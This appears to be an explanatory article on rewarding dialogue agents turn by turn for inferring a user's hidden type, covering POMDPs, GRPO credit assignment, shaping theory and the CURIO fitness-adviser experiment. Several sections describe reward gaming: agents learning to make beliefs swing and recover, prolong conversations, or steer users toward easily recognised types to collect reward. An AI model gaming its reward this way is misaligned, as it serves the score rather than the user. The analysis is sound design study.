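# Turn-by-turn rewards for learning a user's hidden type in conversation

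## Conversation as inference about a hidden user type

A dialogue agent, such as an AI assistant, often has to advise someone it knows nothing about. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, imagine two people who each tell an assistant that they have a headache and ask what to do. One is pregnant and must avoid ibuprofen. The other is a marathon runner with a race tomorrow, for whom fast-acting ibuprofen is the right choice. Their messages are identical, so the assistant cannot tell from them which advice to give. It has to ask, because the pregnant user does not know that ibuprofen could harm her fetus and may not think to mention her pregnancy.

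Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a language model to ask users questions. The model holds many conversations, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. The natural choice is an *outcome reward*, given once at the end of the conversation and based on how well the model's advice suited the user. Learning what to ask from this reward alone is slow. If the model asks five questions and then gives good advice, the reward does not show which question helped, or whether the model guessed well. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a *belief reward* after every user reply, computed from the change in the model's estimate of the user's type.

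The *user type* is the hidden fact that the agent must infer. In the headache case, it is pregnancy or an upcoming race; elsewhere it might be a learning style, a preference profile or a goal. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible types, given the conversation so far, and the *user model* reads the conversation and outputs the belief. The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a rule for choosing the next utterance. In some systems, the policy is also the user model. Training requires thousands of conversations, more than live volunteers could reasonably supply. Developers therefore usually use a *simulated user*, a language model prompted or trained to play a person of known type, though it may not reply as real people would.

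### A decision process with one hidden part

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. For a conversation, the state sₜ is the transcript up to turn t, the action aₜ is the agent's next utterance, and the next state sₜ₊₁ is the transcript with that utterance and the user's reply added. Wan and colleagues add the user type u to the state and assume it stays the same throughout the conversation. The agent observes the transcript but never u, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

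The type enters in two places. The user's reply follows the probabilities T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u), and the reward is R(sₜ, aₜ | u). Because replies depend on the type, an agent can infer it; because rewards depend on it too, inferring it pays. The agent starts from a belief b₀ and revises it by Bayes' rule after each reply:

bₜ₊₁(u) ∝ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u) · bₜ(u)

The new probability of each type is its old probability multiplied by the probability that a user of that type would have given this reply, rescaled so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

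In the headache example, each type has probability 0.5. The agent asks whether the user has seen a doctor in the past month. Suppose a pregnant user would say yes with probability 0.8 and a runner with probability 0.2. This user is pregnant and says yes.

| User type | Belief before | Probability of "yes" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Runner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

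The products sum to 0.5, and dividing 0.40 by 0.5 gives 0.8. A second, independent answer of the same strength would raise the belief to about 0.94. But one pregnant user in five would say no, and that misleading answer would lower the belief in the truth from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaged over both answers a pregnant user might give, the belief still rises from 0.5 to 0.68. A question that both types answer alike doesn't change the belief.

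Asking the question helps the agent give better advice. The agent can use its belief to calculate the expected reward of each possible recommendation, Σᵤ bₜ(u) R(sₜ, aₜ | u), and choose the one with the highest value. If suitable advice has a reward of 1 and unsuitable advice has a reward of 0, the expected reward is 0.5 without the question and 0.8 after it, whichever way the user answers. The question itself receives no reward, and the 0.3 improvement it produces is included in the later outcome reward.

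Nobody can write down T for people who talk freely, so Wan and colleagues replace the exact calculation with a user model. This is a language model that takes the transcript as input and outputs a probability for each type. These probabilities may differ from the ones Bayes' rule would give.

This formulation is older than language models. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, applied it to systems that make decisions for a user and must first find out what the user wants. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1. At each step the system either asks the user a question or makes a final decision, which ends the process. Every question carries a penalty, partly for the user's effort, and every answer may be wrong with a known probability. The final decision earns its expected utility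 for this user, so the best policy stops asking once further questions are not expected to improve the decision enough to outweigh their penalties.

Earlier work had chosen one query at a time, by how much its answer would improve the decision. Boutilier built a small example in which this method never selects a query. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user likes some neighbouring pair (utility 0.9 to 1) and hardly values the other four (0 to 0.1). The pair is unknown to the system. Each of six risky decisions produces one member of a neighbouring pair, with equal probability, while a seventh guarantees a safe outcome worth 0.7 to 0.8. At the midpoints of these ranges, the safe decision is worth 0.75 and any risky one 0.35. If an answer reveals that the user likes one particular outcome, two pairs remain possible and the value of the best risky decision rises to 0.725, still below 0.75. No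 single answer changes the decision, so a method that looks only one query ahead gives every query a value of zero. Yet two or three correct answers identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95, minus 0.02 for each query.

### One reward for every user

Most chat assistants learn how to respond through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People are shown pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model r to these choices, usually under the Bradley-Terry assumption that a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). They then train the policy to score highly on r while keeping it close to the original model. They usually measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as two probability distributions move apart.

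RLHF fits a single reward function r for all users. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes r as the utility function of a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain comparisons made by people who disagree. This r averages over users in an unusual way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others and ignores how strongly anyone prefers it.

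Their example is a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention it less. If the omission raises utility by 0.1 for 80% of students and lowers it by 1 for the other 20%, average utility falls by 0.12, but the omission still wins 80% of the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss can be much larger in the worst case. For RLHF, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility under the trained policy can grow exponentially in the parameter that governs how closely people's choices follow their utilities.

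A policy that could discover each student's income would not have to choose between the two groups. But a reward model that isn't given the user's type gives the policy little incentive to discover it, because the same transcript gets the same score for every user. Wan and colleagues point out that conventional RLHF also tends to score single responses. A question that helps only three turns later therefore looks unhelpful. Scoring the whole conversation against the user's actual type solves both problems, but leaves the policy with few scores to learn from.

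### From scores to a changed policy

Policy-gradient methods turn scores into changes in the policy's parameters. The policy produces a complete conversation, called a rollout, and training shifts the parameters so that the words in it become more probable if the rollout went well and less probable if it went badly. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the standard form step by step. Without discounting of later rewards, it is

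∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected total reward, θ is the parameters of the policy π, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move θ to make action aₜ more likely. The weight A is the *advantage*, which is the expected reward after taking this action minus the expected reward from the same state when the policy acts as usual. If the headache agent asks its question half the time and guesses otherwise, its usual expected reward is 0.65. Asking leads to an expected reward of 0.8, so its advantage is +0.15, while the advantage of guessing is −0.15. Subtracting the usual expected reward does not change the gradient on average, but it removes a lot of noise.

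The difficulty is to know the usual expectation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network of similar size to predict it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts from the same starting point and uses their mean score instead. The advantage of rollout i is

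Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two conversations out of eight score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25 before the division.

If all eight rollouts score the same, every score equals the mean and the rewards produce no update. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, still changes the parameters, as *ExTra* (2026) notes in a lemma. Suppose an agent that does not yet ask questions recommends ibuprofen to everyone. Eight rollouts with the pregnant user all score 0 and eight with the runner all score 1, so neither group's rewards produce an update, although the policy is wrong for half its users. Learning starts only when some rollout gives different advice. Even then, a rollout that asks the pregnant user a question and advises well gets the same credit as one that avoids ibuprofen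 by luck. Asking earns more credit than guessing only over many users, because the lucky guess fails with runners.

### Which question earned the score

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of a rollout produced its result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, describes how the problem grew. Early RLHF scored one response of perhaps 500 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). An agent that acts over many turns still tends to get one score, so credit assignment has to identify which turn mattered and which tokens within it did. GRPO with an outcome reward identifies neither. Mishra and colleagues prove that it gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so the decisive question and the small talk around it become more probable together.

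Wan and colleagues analyse a simplified conversation in which the agent picks a fixed number of questions from a catalogue, their order does not matter, and only a few are useful. In the stricter of their two versions, the agent scores 1 if it asked every useful question and 0 otherwise. If the catalogue holds 20 questions, 2 of them useful, and the agent asks 5 at random, it succeeds in one conversation out of 19, and in each success three of the five questions that get credit are useless. With GRPO, most groups would contain no successes. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N rollouts with success probability p contains both successes and failures as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − pᴺ. For groups of eight, that is about 35% in this example, and it falls to 7% if three questions are useful.

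Bose and colleagues argue that the number of conversations needed to learn from a terminal reward grows exponentially with the number of questions. For example, five questions asked in order from a list of 20 make more than 1.8 million possible sequences. That count applies to a blind search, but a language model starts with some sense of what to ask, and what it learns from one sequence carries over to similar ones, so the count is a poor guide to how long a real training run would take. Their more basic point, which does not depend on the count, is that the user's answers contain detailed information about the user, and an outcome reward reduces all of it to a single number.

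With a reward at each turn, the agent can learn which questions were useful from a single conversation, instead of having to compare whole conversations. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses such rewards for step-by-step mathematics. It normalizes the rewards of all steps across the group, then credits each token with the sum of the normalized rewards that come after it. Mishra and colleagues object that plain GRPO misjudges the advantage when rewards arrive at every turn, because it counts rewards from earlier turns that the current utterance cannot affect. Their own argument about baselines weakens this objection. Earlier rewards do not depend on what the policy chooses now, so they cancel out of the gradient on average and only add noise.

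In a real conversation, nobody labels the useful questions, but the change in belief can substitute for that label as soon as the user replies. In Boutilier's ring, the first correct answer does not change the best decision, but it raises the probability of the true pair from 1/6 to either 1/4 or 1/2, so a belief reward would credit the question immediately.

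## Reward formulas and whether they change what the agent learns to do

Several formulas turn a change in belief into a reward. All of them reward a question that raises the probability of the user's true type from 0.5 to 0.8. They differ in the reward the agent receives if a later reply moves the belief back, and some let the agent collect reward without learning more about the user.

### Seven formulas

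Let u* be the user's true type, bₜ(u*) the probability that the user model assigns to it before the agent's utterance at turn t, and bₜ₊₁(u*) the probability after the user's reply. The entropy of a belief, H(b) = −Σᵤ b(u) log b(u), measures its uncertainty. It is zero when one type has probability 1 and highest when all types are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a belief split evenly between two types has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.693 nats.

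Wan and colleagues tested six formulas. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained models to play Twenty Questions with a seventh. In their game the hidden fact is a secret word, which takes the place of the user type. Without discounting of later rewards, and with K possible types, the formulas are:

| Reward | Formula | Needs the true type? | Wan and colleagues' name |
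|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | bₜ₊₁(u*) − bₜ(u*) | Yes | DiffAcc |
| Rise in log probability | log bₜ₊₁(u*) − log bₜ(u*) | Yes | DiffLogAcc |
| Fall in entropy | H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) | No | DiffEnt |
| Level of probability | bₜ₊₁(u*) − 1/K | Yes | Acc |
| Level of certainty | log K − H(bₜ₊₁) | No | Ent |
| Divergence between beliefs | Σᵤ bₜ₊₁(u) log[bₜ₊₁(u) / bₜ(u)] | No | InfoGain |
| Log rise clipped at zero | max(log bₜ₊₁(u*) − log bₜ(u*), 0) | Yes | (none) |

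A formula that contains u* gives a *grounded reward*. Developers can compute it in training because they chose the simulated user's type. The other formulas would work with real users of unknown type, but they cannot distinguish a correct belief from a confident mistake. If a misleading answer lowers the belief in the truth from 0.5 to 0.2, entropy falls by 0.19, the same as if the belief had risen to 0.8. Grounded rewards for that answer are negative, with a change of −0.30 in probability and −0.92 in log probability.

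Taking logarithms changes which questions earn the most reward. Doubling a probability always earns 0.69, whether it goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.5 to 1. Without the logarithm, the same two changes earn 0.01 and 0.5. The log form therefore suits a game with a thousand possible words, where the right answer is still very improbable after the early questions. But the log reward is unbounded, so a user model that lowers the true type's probability to almost zero produces a very large penalty.

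Suppose there are two types, and the belief in the true one rises from 0.5 to 0.8, falls back to 0.5, and rises to 0.8 again over three turns. The table compares this with a single step from 0.5 to 0.8. Its figures, like those in the other worked examples based on the headache case, are calculated from the formulas, not taken from published results. Totals are rounded after adding.

| Reward | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total | Single step |
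|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rise in log probability | 0.47 | −0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Fall in entropy | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Level of probability | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Level of certainty | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Divergence between beliefs | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Log rise clipped at zero | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

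The three differenced rewards depend only on where the belief starts and ends. The divergence is positive whichever way the belief moves, so every further fall and recovery adds 0.42. The clipped log rise is zero when the belief falls and adds 0.47 for each recovery. An agent trained on either can therefore earn more by making the belief fall and recover repeatedly. With the two level rewards, an agent can earn more without changing the belief. For example, an agent that holds the belief at 0.8 for ten turns earns 3.0 from the level of probability, so it gains by keeping the conversation going.

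Auzina and colleagues clip the reward so that the agent does not lose reward when its confidence in the right word drops for a while. Clipping gave the most stable training of the scalings they compared. Their full reward for a turn is the game score plus the clipped rise in log confidence times a weight (0.1 worked best), minus penalties for bad formatting, repeated questions and extra turns. These penalties make it harder for the agent to gain reward by letting its confidence fall and rise again.

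### The log rise and expected information gain

The *expected information gain* of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. In the headache example, the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500 whichever answer the user gives, so the gain is 0.193. The log rise also averages 0.193. A pregnant user says yes with probability 0.8, for a reward of 0.470, and no with probability 0.2, for a reward of −0.916, so the average is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. The example is symmetrical, so the average is the same for the runner.

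The two agree for any question as long as the belief is calibrated, meaning that among all conversations that lead to the same belief, each type is the true one as often as the belief implies. Bayes' rule with the right reply probabilities produces such a belief. After a given reply, type u is then the true one with probability bₜ₊₁(u), and the average log rise is

Σᵤ bₜ₊₁(u) [log bₜ₊₁(u) − log bₜ(u)]

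This is the divergence between the two beliefs. The average of bₜ₊₁(u) over the possible replies is bₜ(u), so the second term becomes H(bₜ) and the whole expression becomes H(bₜ) − E[H(bₜ₊₁)], the expected information gain. So with a calibrated belief, the log rise, the fall in entropy and the divergence all have the same expected value.

This makes the divergence look safer than the table suggested. If the user model's belief is calibrated, the expected total divergence over a conversation cannot exceed the entropy at the start, which is 0.693 for two equally likely types. The belief may still swing back and forth in one conversation, but no choice of questions can use those swings to raise the average total above that limit. A language model used as a user model has no such limit. If the agent finds wording that pushes the model's output back and forth, it can collect reward at every turn.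 Policies in Wan and colleagues' tutoring experiment did learn to cause sharp shifts.

Clipping makes the average reward larger than the information gain, even when the belief is calibrated. The headache question has an average clipped reward of 0.8 × 0.470 = 0.376, about twice its information gain. A much weaker question, which one type answers yes with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45, has an information gain of only 0.005 but an average clipped reward of 0.052. The headache question provides 38 times as much information but only seven times as much reward. Unless the penalty for extra turns is large enough, an agent gets more total reward by asking many weak questions than by asking one good one.

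### Earlier rewards for knowing more

An ordinary POMDP cannot reward an agent for being certain, because its rewards depend only on the hidden state and the action. With two possible states, the expected reward for any action at a 50:50 belief is the average of its rewards when the agent is certain of one state or the other. A reward for certainty would have to be higher in both of those cases than at 50:50. Araya-López and colleagues extended POMDPs in 2010 with rewards that depend on the agent's belief. Such a reward suits tasks whose goal is to find something out, but it adds a second goal for an assistant meant to give good advice.

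VIME (Houthooft et al., 2016) applied a similar idea to agents exploring an unfamiliar environment. Wan and colleagues, who took their divergence formula from this work, describe an agent that keeps a model of how the environment responds to its actions and earns a reward for becoming less uncertain about it. In a single environment, the reward fades as the agent runs out of things to learn. But a dialogue agent meets a new user in every conversation and starts again from its initial belief, so the reward remains available throughout training, along with any wrong incentive it creates.

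Rewards for exploration have repeatedly led to unwanted behavior. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for observations it cannot predict stays in front of a television that flips channels at random. They explain such failures by separating information from its value. The value of what an agent has learned is the extra reward an optimal agent could expect to earn by using it. Watching the television adds to the agent's history but does not help it earn more reward, so the added information has zero value.

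Belief rewards can fail in the same way, because they reward the agent for how much it learns about the user's type rather than how much that knowledge helps. Suppose paracetamol is the best advice for both the pregnant user and the runner. Asking which of them is writing still has an information gain of 0.193 but a value of zero.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the extra rewards that developers can add to any task without changing which policies are best. The developer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a score, and adds

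F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the one that the task already applies to each later reward. The theorem has two parts. For any potential, the policies that are optimal with F are the ones that were optimal without it. And for any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy optimal.

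The proof of the first part adds up the extra rewards over N turns:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), for t = 0 to N − 1

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount, once added and once subtracted, so it cancels. This is called telescoping. If the task never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

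For the second part, Ng and colleagues construct a task in which the faulty reward leads the agent to make the worse choice, and Lidayan and colleagues give a version of the same construction. Suppose an extra reward exceeds the potential-based form by Δ on some transition, and the agent can choose between this transition and an alternative whose ordinary reward is higher by Δ/2. The alternative is better, but with the extra reward the agent gets Δ/2 more by choosing the first transition. In a particular task the faulty incentive may never affect a choice, but developers who don't know the full task cannot count on that.

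Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards outside this form. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes the typical case, in which an agent repeatedly returns to a place that earns a reward because it is not penalized for leaving. The clipped log rise has the same structure, since it rewards the agent for returning to high belief and does not penalize it when belief falls.

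Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, replaced the potential of a state with the potential of a belief, making the extra reward γΦ(bₜ₊₁) − Φ(bₜ). They state that the optimal policy does not change and leave the proof to a later publication, but the sum telescopes as it does for states. The starting belief and the transcript determine the current belief, so it can take the place of the state. Wan and colleagues rely on this result for their three differenced rewards, whose potentials are b(u*), log b(u*) and −H(b). When they discount, they multiply the new potential by γ, as the theorem requires.

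Lidayan and colleagues prove a version that fits the training of dialogue agents even more closely. Their agent must learn, while acting, about an environment drawn at random from a known distribution. The potential may depend on the full history of the interaction. In a dialogue, each user is an environment and the transcript is the history.

### What is left when the conversation ends

Conversations end after a limited number of turns, so γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero. Grześ shows that this remaining term can change the best policy, because the agent's actions influence which state it ends in. In his example, an agent chooses between a final state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of 0, the agent receives 1000γ for going to the first state and 100 + 10γ for going to the second, so it wrongly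 chooses the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

His remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state the conversation ends in. On the final turn, the agent then loses everything it gained from the potential along the way. Suppose paracetamol is right for both users, and asking a question uses up 0.05 of the user's patience. The question raises the expected belief in the truth from 0.5 to 0.68. Without the remedy, an agent rewarded for the rise in this belief gains 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13 by asking a pointless question. With the remedy and no discounting, it earns 0.18 − 0.05 − 0.68 = −0.55 if it asks and −0.50 if it doesn't, so it gives the advice straight away.

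Wan and colleagues' formulas contain no such correction. As written, they train the agent to maximise the outcome reward plus a weighted score for its final belief. In their fitness task, where the agent has to identify which of eight exercise plans suits the user, the belief reward for a rise in probability has a weight of 5 and the outcome reward has a weight of 3. An agent that goes from an even belief over the plans to certainty can therefore earn up to 4.4 before discounting, compared with 3 for the correct recommendation. The larger belief reward probably does little harm, because an agent that has identified the right plan can recommend it.

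Their tutoring task is different, because its outcome reward does not take the student's learning style into account. If the theorem held exactly, adding a belief reward would leave the best tutor unchanged, with no new reason to adapt to the student. Yet Wan and colleagues expect the belief reward to produce a personalised tutor here. That can happen only if the remaining term changes the goal or training stops before it reaches the best policy. For this task, the developers seem to want the goal to change.

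Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling the final potential when it measures information, because what an agent learns in one episode keeps some of its value after the episode ends. This is true of an agent that explores the same environment over many episodes, but much less so of an assistant that talks to a stranger and keeps no memory of them for the next conversation.

They also prove that the distortion fades during training if the potential is bounded and never decreases. A belief about a user fails the second condition because it can fall within a conversation and starts again with each new user. For tasks cut off after k steps, they bound the loss in ordinary reward by 2γᵏ times the potential's largest absolute value. If the potential is the probability of the true type, shifted to run from −0.5 to 0.5, ten turns with γ = 0.95 give a bound of about 0.6, which is weak if the outcome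 reward runs from 0 to 1. There is no such bound for log b(u*), because it can fall without limit.

Discounting also has an effect that depends on the sign of the potential. Suppose the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on the first turn and stays there, with γ = 0.95 and no correction at the end.

| Reward | Conversation ends after turn 1 | Ends after nine more uninformative turns |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 0.26 | −0.02 |
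| Rise in log probability | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Fall in entropy | 0.22 | 0.39 |

The probability is a positive potential, so each turn in which the agent learns nothing reduces its reward. The log probability and the negative entropy are negative potentials, so the agent receives a small reward for each such turn. The discount on the outcome reward has the opposite effect, and the weights determine which effect is stronger. Setting the final potential to zero removes the difference between the two columns.

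Leaving γ out of the formula while still discounting later rewards causes another small error. With γ = 0.95, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.30, but a fall back to 0.5 one turn later subtracts only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, so the agent gains 0.015 without having learned anything.

### Hidden types and wrong user models

Wan and colleagues state the belief theorem for potentials that depend only on the belief. Two of their three potentials, b(u*) and log b(u*), also depend on the true type, which the agent cannot see. The telescoping argument still works. For a user of any given type, the extra rewards add up to γᴺΦ(b_N, u*) − Φ(b₀, u*). The agent's utterances cannot change the type or the starting belief, so the average of −Φ(b₀, u*) over users is the same for every policy. If the final potential is zero, the extra rewards therefore leave the best policy unchanged.

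Grounding the reward in the user's true type becomes important when the user model is wrong. With a calibrated belief, it doesn't change the average reward much. If the belief is b, the average value of log b(u*) is −H(b), so the rise in log b(u*) and the fall in entropy have the same expected value. The average value of b(u*) is Σᵤ b(u)², which is 0.68 for a belief of 0.8 and 0.2, as in the headache example.

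The theorem holds even for a bad user model, because the potential can be any function. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the whole history of states. A user model that reads a transcript can therefore serve as the potential, even if it outputs nonsense. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a learned model to supply the potential and also notes that the guarantee does not depend on whether the potential is correct.

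Errors in the user model matter when the final potential is not zero, because the agent's total reward then depends on the user model's final belief. A grounded potential gives more reward when that belief identifies the true type, but negative entropy gives more reward for any confident belief, even a wrong one. An agent trained with negative entropy can therefore increase its reward by steering the conversation until the user appears to be the type that is easiest to recognise.

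A user model that changes during training raises a separate problem. In Auzina and colleagues' method, the policy is also the user model, because the belief is the probability that the policy gives to the secret word, so every policy update also changes the potential. The vision-language paper cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, is more cautious about practice and describes the relationship between the speed of reward adaptation and the stability of learning as unresolved.

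### The same best policy, but a different way to it

The shaping theorem is about the expected returns of policies, not which policy a training run will find or how soon. Eck and colleagues wanted extra rewards because their agent planned only a few moves ahead and could not find the best policy. They used RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot on a grid earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one and earns 10 for leaving. An agent that plans only a few moves ahead tends to take the sure 10 for leaving. The robot earned much more when they added a potential that favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving, although this did not change the best policy for a planner with no limit on how far ahead it could look.

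Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how shaping affects agents that learn a value for each action in each state. An agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no such rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, and the agent has to unlearn any errors in it.

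Policy-gradient methods don't start from a table of values, and one consequence of the theorem for them is that the rise in potential a question causes can cancel out of that question's credit. Suppose that training credits each utterance with all the rewards that follow it, discounted from that turn, and that the final potential is zero. The belief rewards from turn t onwards then add up to −Φ(bₜ), where bₜ is the belief before the agent asked its question.

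What remains acts as a baseline, like the group mean in GRPO, so on average it does not change the direction of the update. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), which studies agents searching for the source of a smell, explains why. Adding a function of the belief to the value of every action cannot change which action is best, because all the actions start from the same belief. So if eight rollouts all end in bad advice, a perfectly potential-based belief reward does not, on average, push the policy towards the better questions among them.

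The immediate credit that makes belief rewards attractive can come from a nonzero final potential, since each question then gets credit for the whole rise in belief that follows it. It can also come from a method that weights nearby rewards more than distant ones. Wan and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation, which combines the rewards with the predictions of a second network. In their settings, each further turn of delay multiplies a reward's weight by about 0.9. Until the second network has learned to predict the belief rewards, a question gets full credit for the rise it causes but loses only part of that credit to the later cancellation.

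Auzina and colleagues go further and credit each turn only with its own reward. They apply GRPO separately at each turn, comparing a turn's reward with the group's rewards at the same turn. Every turn's reward includes the game's final score, so the agent is still rewarded for success. But if a later answer reverses the belief, the earlier question keeps its full credit. This gives the agent a clear signal about each question, but the belief reward teaches it to look only one question ahead. Because the rewards are not summed across turns, the potentials cannot cancel, and the theorem would not apply even without the clipping.

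In an experiment by Lidayan and colleagues, the choice of potential decided whether shaping helped. They used Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to the goal and must first build momentum by climbing the opposite slope. The car loses 1 point of reward per step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. They first rewarded the car directly for its distance from the bottom of the valley. It climbed higher early in training but eventually learned to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the extra reward.

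They then used the same distance as a potential. This preserved the best policy, but the car learned no faster, possibly because it lost reward each time it rolled back down, which it must do to build momentum. Finally, they used a smoothed record of the *greatest* distance so far, so the car no longer lost reward for rolling back or gained any for repeating an old climb. It reached the goal sooner and did not learn to avoid it.

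Clipping the reward at zero addresses the same difficulty in conversation, where a good line of questioning may lower the belief in the truth for a turn or two. A potential equal to the highest log probability that the true type has reached so far would also avoid penalizing the agent for these drops. If the true type's probability went from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5, and then to 0.8 again, this potential would give a reward of 0.47 on the first turn and nothing afterwards, while the clipped reward would total 0.94. Auzina and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so whether it would train a better questioner is unknown.

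## A fitness adviser rewarded for identifying the right exercise plan

Wan and colleagues call their method CURIO, short for Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective. They presented it with two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. In the first, a language model plays a health adviser that questions a simulated user and then recommends an exercise plan. Only one plan is right for each user, so the adviser has to find out what type of user it is talking to.

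### The users and the plans

Wan and colleagues created 1,000 simulated users, 800 for training and 200 held out for testing. Each user has a profile of 20 attributes. A fixed rule uses five of them to assign the user one of eight exercise strategies, so the other 15 don't affect the right answer. The adviser never sees the profile, but it can ask questions over several rounds. It earns the outcome reward only if its final choice matches the strategy the rule assigned.

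In this task, a user's type is the exercise plan that is right for them. Two users with very different profiles have the same type if the rule gives them the same plan. There are eight plans, so the user model covers only eight types, and an adviser that picked a plan at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

Because a rule determines the answer, a short script can score the recommendation without error. Real fitness advice is harder to score, since several plans may suit the same person and trainers may disagree about which is best.

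Wan and colleagues say ordinary training has trouble with tasks like this because the reward comes late, as discussed earlier, and because some types of user are more common than others. If 40% of users needed the same plan, an adviser could succeed 40% of the time by recommending it to everyone. Training could leave the adviser with that habit, because asking questions doesn't help until it has also learned how to use the answers.

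### One training episode

Each episode uses three language models. According to Silva's commentary on the method, *deepmind curio*, the policy and the simulated user are both Gemma 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and the user model is the larger Gemma 7B. Training changes only the policy. The user model's instructions list the traits that matter for choosing a plan.

On each turn, the policy asks a question and the simulated user answers from its profile. The user model then reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each of the eight plans. The belief reward for that turn is the change in either the probability of the right plan or the entropy of the whole belief. After the last exchange, the policy names a plan and the script checks it.

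Suppose the belief reward is the rise in probability, with the earlier weights of 5 and 3, and the user model starts by assigning equal probability to each type. The conversation might go as follows. The beliefs are invented, and the rewards leave out discounting.

| Turn | Adviser's action | Belief in the right plan afterwards | Weighted belief reward | Weighted outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
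| 1 | Asks about a relevant trait | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 2 | Asks about an irrelevant trait | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Asks about a relevant trait | 0.60 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 4 | Asks about a relevant trait | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 5 | Recommends the right plan | 0.90 | 0 | 3 |

The belief reward separates the wasted question on turn 2 from the useful ones around it.

Training also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Leaving out discounting again, the reward for turn t is

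rₜ = 5 × (belief reward) + 3 × (outcome reward, last turn only) − β log[π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)]

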